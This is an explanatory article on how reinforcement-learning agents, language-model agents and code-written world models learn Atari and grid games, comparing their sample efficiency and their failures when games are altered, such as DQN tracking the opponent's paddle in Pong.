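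- The smallest reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 12 levels out of 108 (11%) in 12 runs. If every run ended on one unsolved level, it reached 24 levels and solved half of them. The table gives 50%.
- DeepSeek V3.2 solved 70 of 108 levels (65%). The same calculation gives 70 out of 82, or 85%, and the table gives 87%.

EMPA fits this pattern less well because its rate is lower in the table (54%) than in the text (64%), which could happen if the number of runs varied between games. For Double DQN, the 28% better indicates how much of a game it could learn, because the higher figure goes up when an agent gets stuck before the hard levels.

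### Counting EfficientZero's practice

The same table leaves out all the steps that EfficientZero V2 spent on its three practice levels. With those steps included, its distance from people is 3.22, slightly worse than Double DQN's. Without them, it looks almost human. Its median number of steps to a first win, averaged over the games, was 173, compared with 73 for people and 4,657 for Double DQN. It solved 80% of levels, probably again counting only those it reached.

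A comparison of learning speed should include the practice on easier levels, which teach the core rules of the game. Neither people nor Double DQN had this practice, so the difference between 173 and 4,657 steps does not measure the advantage of a learned model over trial and error.

The lower figure suggests that what EfficientZero V2 learned in practice often carried over to new levels, as one would hope of a world model. But the transfer was unreliable. On *Zelda*, its median first win took 386 steps, while a quarter of its first wins took more than about 24,600.

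With a budget of 1,600 steps, including practice, EfficientZero V2 and Double DQN rarely got beyond the first two or three levels of a game, while the reasoning models reached an average of four to six.

### Reasoning models without a rule language

Seven of the eight reasoning models came closer than EMPA to the human pace of discovery. But this measure of distance includes only levels that a player won. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the seven, solved just 11% of the levels, while EMPA solved 64%. A limit on total steps also prevented the reasoning models from recording the kind of very late wins that increased Double DQN's distance from people. Their solve rates are therefore at least as important. The best of them, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%, about the same as EMPA and ten percentage points below people.

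A run of DeepSeek V3.2 on *Zelda*, using a shorter prompt with no description of game mechanics, shows how such a model can learn a game within a single conversation. To find out which coloured square it controlled, the model first chose "up" and saw the dark blue square move. After its first win, it inferred that the aim was to carry the orange object to the green one. Later it touched a gold object and died, and concluded that gold might be an enemy even though it sounds like treasure.

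These results suggest that the bare language model in *Language and Experience* may have failed partly because it was older and had only its short notes to carry lessons from one step to the next. Written reasoning seems to matter a great deal. When Botos and colleagues switched it off, DeepSeek V3.2's solve rate fell from 65% to 18%, and the largest Qwen model's fell from 55% to 19%. Without it, none of the eight models solved more than 31% of levels, which is close to Double DQN's 28%.

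After their first win, the reasoning models were less efficient than people. Smaller models often repeated their first winning route exactly, including pointless detours such as visiting the door before fetching the key. The reasoning models had also been trained on a very large amount of text before playing these games, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot control for that. Hiding the objects' names prevents a model from recognising a key by its label, but a model trained on text about thousands of games will still predict that the game contains something like a key.

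### Predicting brain activity

Botos and colleagues also tested how well each agent's internal activity predicted the brain activity of 21 of the players. They showed the agents the game states that a person had seen, fitted a regression from the agents' activity to the brain signal, and tested it on levels left out of the fitting. In visual areas, the best reasoning models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.07 to 0.10 with the signal, while EfficientZero V2, the best of the reinforcement learners, stayed below 0.015. As a control, the researchers tested copies of three reasoning models with random weights. These copies predicted brain activity about as well as the reinforcement learners did, and the trained versions did 6.4 to 6.9 times better. Double DQN's weak match to the brain is thus no better than an untrained network can produce. The test is also weak evidence about how people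 learn a game, because the researchers cleared the reasoning models' memory between game states and measured only their response to the current one.

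## Models written as programs on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

The reasoning models in Botos and colleagues' study worked out each move in words as they played. A language model can also write what it has learned about a game as a program and use an ordinary search algorithm to plan with it, as TheoryCoder did on simple grid games. Atari games are harder to capture in a program because objects move a few pixels at a time, a jump lasts many frames, and identical screens can correspond to different internal states.

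### One program, repaired against play

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind. WorldCoder asks a language model for Python functions that return the next state and the reward for any state and action. It runs the code on the moves it has recorded and compares the predictions with what happened. If they differ, the language model tries to repair the code.

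The first version of WorldCoder kept several candidate programs and used Thompson sampling to choose which to repair next, as Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*. The agent draws a random number for each candidate from a distribution that reflects how well that candidate has done so far, then repairs the candidate with the highest number. Good programs are repaired most often, but poor ones are still chosen occasionally.

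WorldCoder requires its program to explain past play and also to be optimistic, meaning that a planner using the program can find a reward. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor has only wandered between cells 1 and 3. A program with no reward anywhere fits the agent's record perfectly but gives the agent no reason to go further. A program that puts a reward beyond cell 5 fits the same record and leads the agent to explore there. If the reward is not there, the new moves contradict the program and WorldCoder starts repairing it again.

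Once the program is finished, the agent can plan without calling the language model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with agents that use the language model itself as the simulator. Dainese and colleagues found that running their code models was between 10,000 and a million times as fast as asking a language model for each prediction.

Tang and colleagues report that WorldCoder needed less play than deep reinforcement learning on grid games and planning tasks. But WorldCoder searches for one program that explains the whole game, which gets harder as the game gets bigger.

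### Hundreds of small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds its model of a game from hundreds of small programs, each covering one rule. "PoE" stands for "product of experts", the formula that combines the programs. The input is a list of objects with their types, positions and velocities, rather than the screen image. This list comes from OCAtari, a tool that works it out from the console's memory.

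PoE-World starts with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play. The *Montezuma's Revenge* demonstration earns no points and only shows events such as climbing and falling. PoE-World then describes short stretches of the demonstration in text to the language model GPT-4o. For example, if the player moves up by four pixels while touching a ladder and some other object, PoE-World prompts GPT-4o for four possible reasons, such as "touching a ladder sets the vertical velocity to −4". It then prompts GPT-4o to turn each reason into a short Python function. Some of the reasons will be wrong, and the next steps are meant to remove them.

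Each function sets one property of one type of object. PoE-World turns that value into a probability distribution, with a peak at the chosen value and a little probability everywhere else. A function whose condition does not hold gives every value the same probability, so it has no effect. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability that rule *i* gives to the value *v*, and $w_i$ is the rule's weight, the combined prediction is

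$$p(v) \propto \prod_i p_i(v)^{w_i}$$

Suppose the player is walking right and touches a wall. One rule sets the horizontal velocity to 2 when the player presses right on a platform. Another sets it to 0 when the player touches a wall. To keep the sums small, let the only possible velocities be 0, 1 and 2, and let each rule give its own value a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. With equal weights, the rules cancel out, and the model is as sure that the player walks through the wall as that the player stops. With a weight of 3 for the wall rule and 1 for the walking rule, the products are:

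| Velocity | Walking rule | Wall rule, cubed | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.0512 | 98.3% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 1.5% |

PoE-World fits its rules' weights to the recorded play, so nobody has to specify that the rule for walls outweighs the rule for walking. It looks for the weights that make the recorded events as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights, and then drops every rule whose weight is below 0.01. After the agent has played more, PoE-World writes new rules and fits the weights again.

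These predictions are often blurred, so the model also learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player hanging beside a rope instead of on it. Removing the constraints barely changed how often the model predicted the next scene exactly (30% instead of 31% on *Montezuma's Revenge*), but the planner reached the key in only two of nine attempts instead of five. A long plan can apparently work despite many small prediction errors, but not if a prediction is physically impossible.

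### Planning a route to the key

Reaching the key takes at least 100 actions, and the game offers eight choices at each step, which makes 8¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. PoE-World avoids searching them by planning on two levels, as TheoryCoder does. It treats each kind of contact, such as standing on a certain platform or holding the rope, as a point on a map. A low-level search inside the model tests whether the player can get from one point to another. The agent then finds the shortest route to the key and tries it in the real game. If one link in the route turns out to be impossible, the agent updates the model, removes that link and plans again.

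This approach takes much more computing time than playing time. Beyond the demonstration, the agent plays at most 3,000 steps, about two and a half minutes at three frames per step. Writing and fitting the rules takes around eight hours, and the planner can run for most of a day, sometimes on 100 processors.

### The scores and the PPO baseline

Piriyakulkij and colleagues used PPO, not DQN, as their trial-and-error baseline. PPO plays for a while, estimates which of its actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more likely. It limits how much each update can change its behaviour and then discards the experience, so it needs a lot of play.

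The table adds DQN's scores from its 2015 test on 49 games.

| Agent | Steps of play | *Pong* | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | −20.7 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each move | Not reported | −20.0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with PoE-World's planner | Demonstration and up to 3,000 | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | Demonstration and up to 3,000 | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | 0 |
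| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 0 |
| DQN | 50 million | 18.9 | 0 |

On *Pong*, PoE-World still loses badly, but it scores eight or nine points a game, while PPO scores none after 100,000 steps. PPO needs more than a million steps to overtake it, but ends up far ahead. The program does much better given only two and a half minutes, but PPO keeps improving with practice.

But PPO is a weak baseline at 100,000 steps. With the same number of steps, Kielak's version of Rainbow, which made extra updates, scored 1.3 on *Pong*, and the best neural world models scored about 20, all from the screen alone. PoE-World's advantage on *Pong* is at a few thousand steps, when those agents have barely started to learn.

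On *Montezuma's Revenge*, more play does not help PPO or DQN, because neither ever finds the first reward. PoE-World does not have to find it by chance, because its planner is given a goal object, here the key. PoE-World was not meant to solve exploration or reward learning. PPO received no such hint, so a fairer test would give it a small reward for getting closer to the key.

But the goal alone was not enough. WorldCoder scored 0 with the same demonstration, planner and $20 budget for OpenAI's models. Its program for *Montezuma's Revenge* was under 100 lines, compared with more than 4,000 for PoE-World, and predicted that the player could fly around the room and fire bullets. This comparison changes only the world model, so it is the study's best evidence that the model matters.

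The score of 100 is the reward for picking up the first key, about 2% of the average score of DeepMind's human tester. The planner is partly random, and the researchers ran it three times with each learned model and counted the repeats as training. The 100 therefore appears to mean that each model succeeded at least once in three tries.

The learned model can also help a trial-and-error learner. When PPO trained inside PoE-World's version of *Pong* before playing the real game, it beat random play after 200,000 real steps, compared with a million without that training. SimPLe takes a similar approach but uses a neural simulator instead of a program.

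Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested only two games because OCAtari's object lists contained errors that they had to repair by hand for each game.

### Predicting eight frames ahead

A model that predicts the next frame correctly can be far off a few frames later. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) return to a single program, this time a complete simulator that can run without the real game. To save space in the language model's input, they select the recorded moves in which something unusual happens, such as a contact or a death, and describe only what changed. They also supply a "skill file" that lists the objects, the actions and the fixed layout, including wall positions, and may also give background on the game and its goals.

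Each model was tested by holding down one action for eight frames in the simulator and in the real emulator, then checking whether the player ended on exactly the same pixel. For the actions that the planner chose on *Montezuma's Revenge*, Mind-Studio was right 48.7% of the time and PoE-World 0.3%. The gap was smaller on positions from random play, where Mind-Studio was right 16% of the time and PoE-World 5%. Requiring an exact match is a harsh test for PoE-World, which was built to give approximate predictions.

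Better predictions did not lead to better play. Dong and colleagues divided the first room into eight milestones, the fifth of which is picking up the key. With the same language model as planner, Mind-Studio, PoE-World and a language model that guessed the next positions all reached five milestones, as did the real emulator, whose predictions are perfect. PoE-World's own planner did not finish within the time the researchers allowed, so the results for PoE-World cover only its predictions.

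Changing the planner made more difference. Claude 4 Sonnet reached all eight milestones with the real emulator and only five with any of the learned models, so an accurate model helped that planner. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached all eight with every source of predictions, even when none of the predictions for its chosen moves was right. It either found the route without them or succeeded through repetition, since the test returned the player to the last milestone after each death.

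### Writing the player instead of the game

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) dropped the world model in *Code to Control*. Their agent prompts a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write a Python function that takes the objects as input and returns an action. The agent plays one episode with that function, then prompts the language model for a better version, including what happened in the episode and the score. After at most 20 episodes, it keeps the best version.

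On *Pong*, this approach reached a score of +18 after seven requests to the language model and 25,312 steps. An early version moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later and allowed a smaller error in the paddle's position, which raised the score from −8 to +18.

The agent scored higher than PPO did after 100,000 steps on all six games. After 20 million steps, PPO led on *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Freeway* but still trailed on *Space Invaders*, *Asterix* and *Fishing Derby*. The finished function chooses an action in 11 microseconds, while planning with WorldCoder's model takes 46 milliseconds per action.

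These scores come from the best single episode of each run, which overstates how well a method with such variable results usually performs. In 72% of the Atari episodes, the controller scored below the best one found earlier in the same run. Ahmed and colleagues also reran PoE-World on *Pong* and got −17 instead of −12. They used a different language model, so this may not be a fair reproduction, but it suggests that PoE-World's lead over a random player is fragile.

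This agent is closer to a trial-and-error learner than to a world model. In *Pong*, it forecasts only the ball's path, by extrapolation. So a program can learn *Pong* quickly without a model of the game, at least when a language model writes the program. *Montezuma's Revenge* was not among the six games, and the method would probably struggle there because revisions need a score to improve on. Ahmed and colleagues say that planning may work better in games that require looking far ahead.

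### Reading the rules from the source code

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, access to each environment's source code, and so to its exact rules. The agent could write a controller, test it and revise it. During play, the controller received only the observations that the competing learners received.

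Their 16 online tasks include battles in *StarCraft*, the control of simulated robots, and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, but no Atari games. On MiniGrid, the baselines were DQN for trial-and-error learning and DreamerV3 for model-based learning, each with 10 million steps. The table gives the average number of steps before each method first succeeded in 80% of episodes. The coding agent went on to succeed every time on all four tasks.

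| MiniGrid task | DQN | DreamerV3 | Coding agent with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DoorKey* | Never | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| *FourRooms* | Never | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| *Dynamic Obstacles* | 533,333 | 3,500,000, in one run of three | 1,643 |
| *Memory* | Never | Never | 1,221 |

*DoorKey* is like a small version of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal, and gets a reward only at the end. DQN's success rate rose to just 12% when the researchers added rewards along the way, so finding the reward was not its only problem. The player also sees only a patch of seven by seven squares, and DQN may have needed a better memory of what it had seen.

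The coding agent beat the model-free learner on 15 of the 16 tasks. It lost to the model-based learner on four, including both tasks with a walking robot. It is strongest where a few clear rules are enough and weaker where success depends on fine physical control.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the source code, giving the agent only a task description and public documentation. The version with the source code scored higher on eight tasks, lower on three and the same on five, including all four MiniGrid tasks. Reading the exact rules did help the agent find shorter routes in *FourRooms* (28 moves instead of 34), because it knew that each inner wall has one opening. But the agent kept most of its large lead over DQN without the source code.

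### What the language model already knew

That result makes it hard to attribute the whole gain to the model of the game. *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge* are among the best-known video games, and a language model has almost certainly been trained on text about both. MiniGrid's code is public too, so even when the researchers withheld it, GPT-6 Astra may have already learned it in training.

The designers also pass on knowledge through their prompts. *Code to Control* tells its model to use velocities to anticipate, because a controller that acts on where things are "will act too late". This is the change that turned −8 into +18. PoE-World's prompt illustrates its task with a player touching a ladder, and both agents receive objects with names such as "ball" or "ladder". The coloured squares in Botos and colleagues' games gave no such clue.

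Memory is probably not the full explanation. GPT-4o may have memorized that the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* can jump, but PoE-World's rule for a jump to the right sets the vertical velocity to −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9 in turn, and these numbers almost certainly came from the demonstration. WorldCoder could draw on the same kind of language model and still predicted a flying player, which also suggests that memory is not enough. In *Mind-Studio*, removing the skill file cut the accuracy of next-frame predictions from 46% to 24% for one language model and from 35% to 14% for another, although a third hardly changed. The first two would have depended less on the file if they had memorized the room in detail.

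None of these Atari experiments hid the objects' names or replaced the game with an unknown one. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controls, on MiniGrid. Its agent, Pinductor, also has a language model write a game's rules as code. It starts from ten demonstrations and revises the code by checking how well the code predicts what the player sees. With three further episodes of play, Pinductor was competitive with PPO and DreamerV3 after 1,000 episodes.

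The language model writes its code against a fixed interface, whose classes represent the game's states, actions and observations. Giving those classes generic names had no detectable effect on the programs, but performance fell when the researchers withheld more information about what things in the game meant. To test prior knowledge alone, they also requested a model once, without revisions. This won 8% of games on a task with lava and 5% on *Four Rooms*, compared with 83% and 80% for the full method. Even on a well-known benchmark, the language model's first guess was poor, and most of the improvement came from checking it against play.

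Pinductor had more trouble with a block-stacking game that the researchers built. It won 60% of games, while a version that could see the hidden state during learning won all of them. Part of the gap came from one rule about what the gripper does at the end of the row. The demonstrations were not enough to determine that rule, and further play did not reliably correct it.

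## Trained agents on altered games

Suppose the five-cell corridor gains a second exit, beyond cell 1, that also pays a reward of 1. The only change is that moving left from cell 1 now wins instead of hitting a wall. An agent that records what each move does can correct one record and plan again. A Q-table has no single entry for the wall, because each entry reflects everything between a cell and a reward, so four of its ten entries are now wrong. Moving left should be worth 1 in cell 1 (up from 0.590), 0.9 in cell 2 (up from 0.590) and 0.81 in cell 3 (up from 0.656), and moving right from cell 1 should be worth 0.81 (up from 0.656).

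DQN is even harder to correct. All its weights jointly produce every Q-value, so nobody can identify the weights that encode a particular rule, and the only practical remedy is more training. A world model written as a program might contain the line "touching a car knocks the chicken back one lane", and a programmer or a learning algorithm can replace that line without changing the rest.

An agent with a model still has to encounter a change to learn about it. If it never moves left from cell 1, its model stays wrong too. The model's advantage is clearest when only the layout changes, as on the later levels of VGDL games, where Double DQN often failed.

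### Breakout with a wall in the middle

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested a rule-based agent on altered versions of *Breakout*. Its rules, called schemas, each list some conditions and one consequence, such as "if the ball is touching a brick of this colour, a reward follows". A schema applies only if all its conditions hold, and an event happens if at least one schema predicts it. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the prediction from schemas φ₁ to φₙ is

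$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - \phi_k)$$

which equals 1 as soon as any φ does. The agent builds its list greedily, adding schemas that never contradict the recorded play and that explain events the existing ones miss. To plan, it picks the nearest reward that looks reachable and works backwards through the schemas to the actions that would produce it.

The schema agent trained on 100,000 frames of a small version of *Breakout*. The comparison agent, A3C, learns by trial and error while playing several copies of a game in parallel, and it trained on 200,000 frames of the standard version. A second A3C agent also received the object information that the schema agent relies on. None of the agents trained on the altered versions.

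| Version of *Breakout* | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The schema agent scored 36.3 on standard *Breakout*, so moving the paddle or adding a wall hardly affected it. Kansky and colleagues do not give A3C's standard score, so we can't tell whether it transferred poorly or never learned the original game well. A3C trained on a thousandth of the frames that DQN normally gets on Atari, though its scores in the table are inflated because they average only its best two runs out of five.

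A further test is fairer, because both methods trained until they stopped improving. Some brick colours gave a reward of +1 and others −1, and the bricks were in random positions during training. In the test, all the +1 bricks were on one side. The schema agent aimed for that side and averaged 5.8, against 1.6 for A3C with object information and −3.8 for A3C without it. The scores varied a lot between episodes, but the schema agent's lead is what one would expect if only it had learned that colour causes the reward.

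The experiment did not include DQN. The results show that learned rules carry over to new layouts, but they do not show how well the agent would cope with a new rule, because no version changed how objects behave.

### DQN on the cartridges' own variants

Many Atari cartridges came with several modes and difficulty settings. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used these to test DQN on small changes that no AI researcher had designed. They trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, a quarter of the usual amount, and then ran it on other versions without further training. They also tried *regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They combined two common forms: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a penalty on large weights.

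| Altered game | DQN from the default version | The same, with regularisation | DQN trained on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| *Freeway*, buses and heavier, faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| *H.E.R.O.*, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| *Breakout*, invisible bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |

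DQN scored 31.4 on the default *Freeway*, close to the best possible, but only half that when the cars sped up and slowed down. With buses and heavier traffic it scored 0.2, while an agent that held down the best single button scored 5.0. So DQN had not learned to go up and avoid the traffic, a strategy that works in every version. During training, its scores on the altered *Freeway* roads first rose and then mostly fell as it fit the default road more closely.

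Regularisation recovered some of the lost score on *Freeway* and *Space Invaders* but made *Breakout* worse, and DQN usually still scored well below one trained on the altered version. Regularisation helped more when training continued on the altered version. After another 50 million frames there, the regularised network scored 25.4 on *Freeway* with buses, compared with 7.5 for a DQN that had spent all 100 million frames on that version. It also scored highest on *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, but came second on *H.E.R.O.* and, narrowly, on *Freeway* with changing speeds. The screen features a DQN learns can therefore be useful in an altered game even when its choices of action no longer work.

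### Easier games that agents lose

The cartridge modes often make a game harder, so a drop in score could partly reflect the added difficulty. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool that alters games by overwriting selected bytes of the console's memory during play. It can stop the cars in *Freeway*, recolour a boxer or remove the enemies from *Seaquest*. The first release had 50 variations on 16 games.

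In 2025, researchers used the tool for a much larger test on 17 games and 32 altered versions, most of them meant to be as easy as the original or easier. The agents had trained only on the original games, and most had trained for 200 million frames. Their weights stayed fixed during the test, and each agent played 30 episodes of every version with sticky actions. *JAXtari* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that deep agents can fail even when the change makes a game easier for people.

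To check that the changes really were simplifications, the researchers had 128 people play 15 of the games in both forms. These were ordinary players, much weaker than the professional testers whose scores serve as the usual reference. Here are average scores on five of the games, before and after the change:

| Altered game | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
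| *Pong*, "lazy" opponent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Kangaroo*, no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Frostbite*, floes in easier positions | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| *Boxing*, player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |

IMPALA is a trial-and-error learner that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. The DQN here is a later implementation, which explains why it scores 5,431 on *Frostbite*, compared with 328 for the 2015 agent.

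DQN outscored these ordinary players on 14 of the 15 original games but on only two of the altered versions. People improved on 13 games and got worse on *Bank Heist* with two police cars and *Ms. Pac-Man* set to another level, so those two changes weren't simplifications. People keep learning as they play, while the agents had stopped learning, so practice may explain some of the human gains, but not DQN's fall from 9,669 to 19 in the altered *Kangaroo*, which had nothing left to avoid.

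To compare agents across games, the researchers measured the change in the margin over random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

*M* is the agent's score and *R* is the score of random play, so −100% means the agent has become no better than random. Applying the formula to the published scores on the 15 games gives these medians. C51's median covers only ten games. The last two agents' medians cover 14 because both agents scored zero on the original *Kangaroo*.

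| Agent | What it receives | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | Screen | −100% |
| PPO | Screen | −98% |
| i-DQN | Screen | −96% |
| DQN | Screen | −95% |
| IMPALA | Screen | −83% |
| PPO, object masks | Screen with everything but the objects blanked out | −98% |
| PPO, planes | One layer per type of object | −69% |
| PPO, class masks | Objects as shapes, marked by type | −61% |
| PPO, binary masks | Objects as identical plain shapes | −33% |
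| PPO, semantic vector | List of objects with their types and positions | −96% |
| ScoBots | Readable concepts computed from the objects | −1% |
| People | Screen | +99% |

IMPALA did better on the altered games than its median suggests. Its interquartile mean stayed above the professional testers' reference because it scored very high on games such as *Star Gunner* and *Space Invaders*. But it scored zero on altered *Bank Heist*, *Frostbite*, *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*. Network design probably does not explain its lead over PPO, which used the same kind of image-processing layers. IMPALA also ran on different software from the rest. In *Boxing* with the fighters' positions switched, IMPALA's score and confidence interval are identical to those for the original game, so some alterations may not have taken effect.

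### Watching the wrong paddle

The ScoBots paper, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), explains the collapse in *Pong*. The computer's paddle constantly follows the ball, so an agent can learn to place its own paddle by watching the opponent's.

Suppose the ball is at height 120 and the opponent's paddle is at 118. An agent that moves to the opponent's height hits the ball just as reliably as one that moves to the ball's. The two heights almost always agree during training, so a network that tracks the opponent has nearly the same Q-values and loss as one that tracks the ball, and training does little to correct it. If the opponent instead stands still at height 50 after returning a shot, as the lazy opponent does, the agent that follows it waits at 50 while the ball arrives at 120, and it loses the point.

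This is *shortcut learning*, which means relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but has no causal connection to it. The shortcut cannot be detected from the training score. DQN averaged 19 on ordinary *Pong*, where 21 is perfect, and anyone would conclude from that score that it had learned to track the ball.

Other failures may have similar causes, though they are harder to trace. In *Freeway*, DQN may have learned to wait for a gap in moving traffic, which never comes when the cars stand still. In *Seaquest* without enemies, people's average score rose from 2,626 to 12,192, but DQN scored 268 and PPO 0, presumably because both agents had earned most of their points by shooting.

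### Do objects fix it?

A common explanation for DQN's failures is that it sees pixels instead of objects, and this seems right for changes of colour. When the player in *Boxing* turned red, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, while the score of a version with a separate input layer for each type of object went from 97 to 96. When the paddle and ball in *Breakout* turned red, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4, while the layered version, whose input leaves out colour, was unaffected.

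Object-based agents did poorly when the game's behavior changed. The "semantic vector" agent, which received the objects' types and positions directly, scored 19 on ordinary *Pong*, as DQN did. With the lazy opponent it scored −20, worse than DQN's −15. A list of objects gives the height of the opponent's paddle as a single number, so the shortcut of relying on that height is at least as easy to learn from the list as from the screen. In *Seaquest* without enemies, every object-based agent scored zero.

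ScoBots lost least by far, and its *Pong* score rose from 16 to 17. It bases its decisions on concepts that a person can read, so anyone who checks can see a shortcut. But its results varied widely between games, which the median doesn't show. Its margin over random play held up or improved on seven of 14 games, but fell by more than 80% on *Bank Heist*, *Bowling*, *Frostbite*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Seaquest*. Its original scores were also lower, such as 21 on *Breakout* against PPO's 391. On the altered games it beat DQN eight times out of 15, which is close to a tie. Some of the mask and layer agents trained for only 40 million frames, so comparisons between the object-based agents and the rest are rough.

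On this evidence, representing a game as objects doesn't fix the problem by itself. It removes one family of misleading cues, but an agent that learns by trial and error can still base its Q-values or action choices on the wrong object. How the agent represents the relations between objects probably matters more. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which moves from absolute to relative representations of objects, uses HackAtari to test its agents on 13 games.

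### World models on altered games

None of the agents in the 2025 test plans with a learned world model. World models written as programs have had some success elsewhere. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that PoE-World's planner still reached the key in a rearranged *Montezuma's Revenge*, but that it did better than PPO on an altered *Pong* only while PPO had little practice. Like Kansky and colleagues, they built their own altered versions, so neither group's scores can be compared with HackAtari's.

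For neural world models, the nearest evidence comes from tests that alter the game's image. *WMAttack* (2026) searches for the small pixel changes that harm DreamerV3 most. The best attacks it found cut the agent's score by 97% on *Bank Heist* and *Boxing* and by 90% on *Amidar*, but had no effect on *Freeway*. Deliberately chosen noise is a harsher test than a change of colour, and it doesn't change the game's rules. The frozen models that Lu and colleagues examined struggled even with unaltered *Pong*.

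There is also reason to expect some neural world models to share DQN's fault. DreamerV3 trains its policy inside a learned simulation, and in a simulation learned from ordinary *Pong* the opponent follows the ball, so the policy can learn the same shortcut. An agent that searches ahead at every move, as EfficientZero does, might avoid it if its model predicts the ball's path independently of the opponent, but its training doesn't guarantee that.

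A program with separate rules should do better with the lazy opponent. Its rule for the opponent's paddle would become wrong, but the planner mainly needs the rule for the ball to return a shot, and that rule would still hold. *JAXtari* makes this prediction easy to test. It rewrites Atari-style games so that researchers can edit the rules and read off the objects directly, without the hand repairs that limited Piriyakulkij and colleagues to two games.
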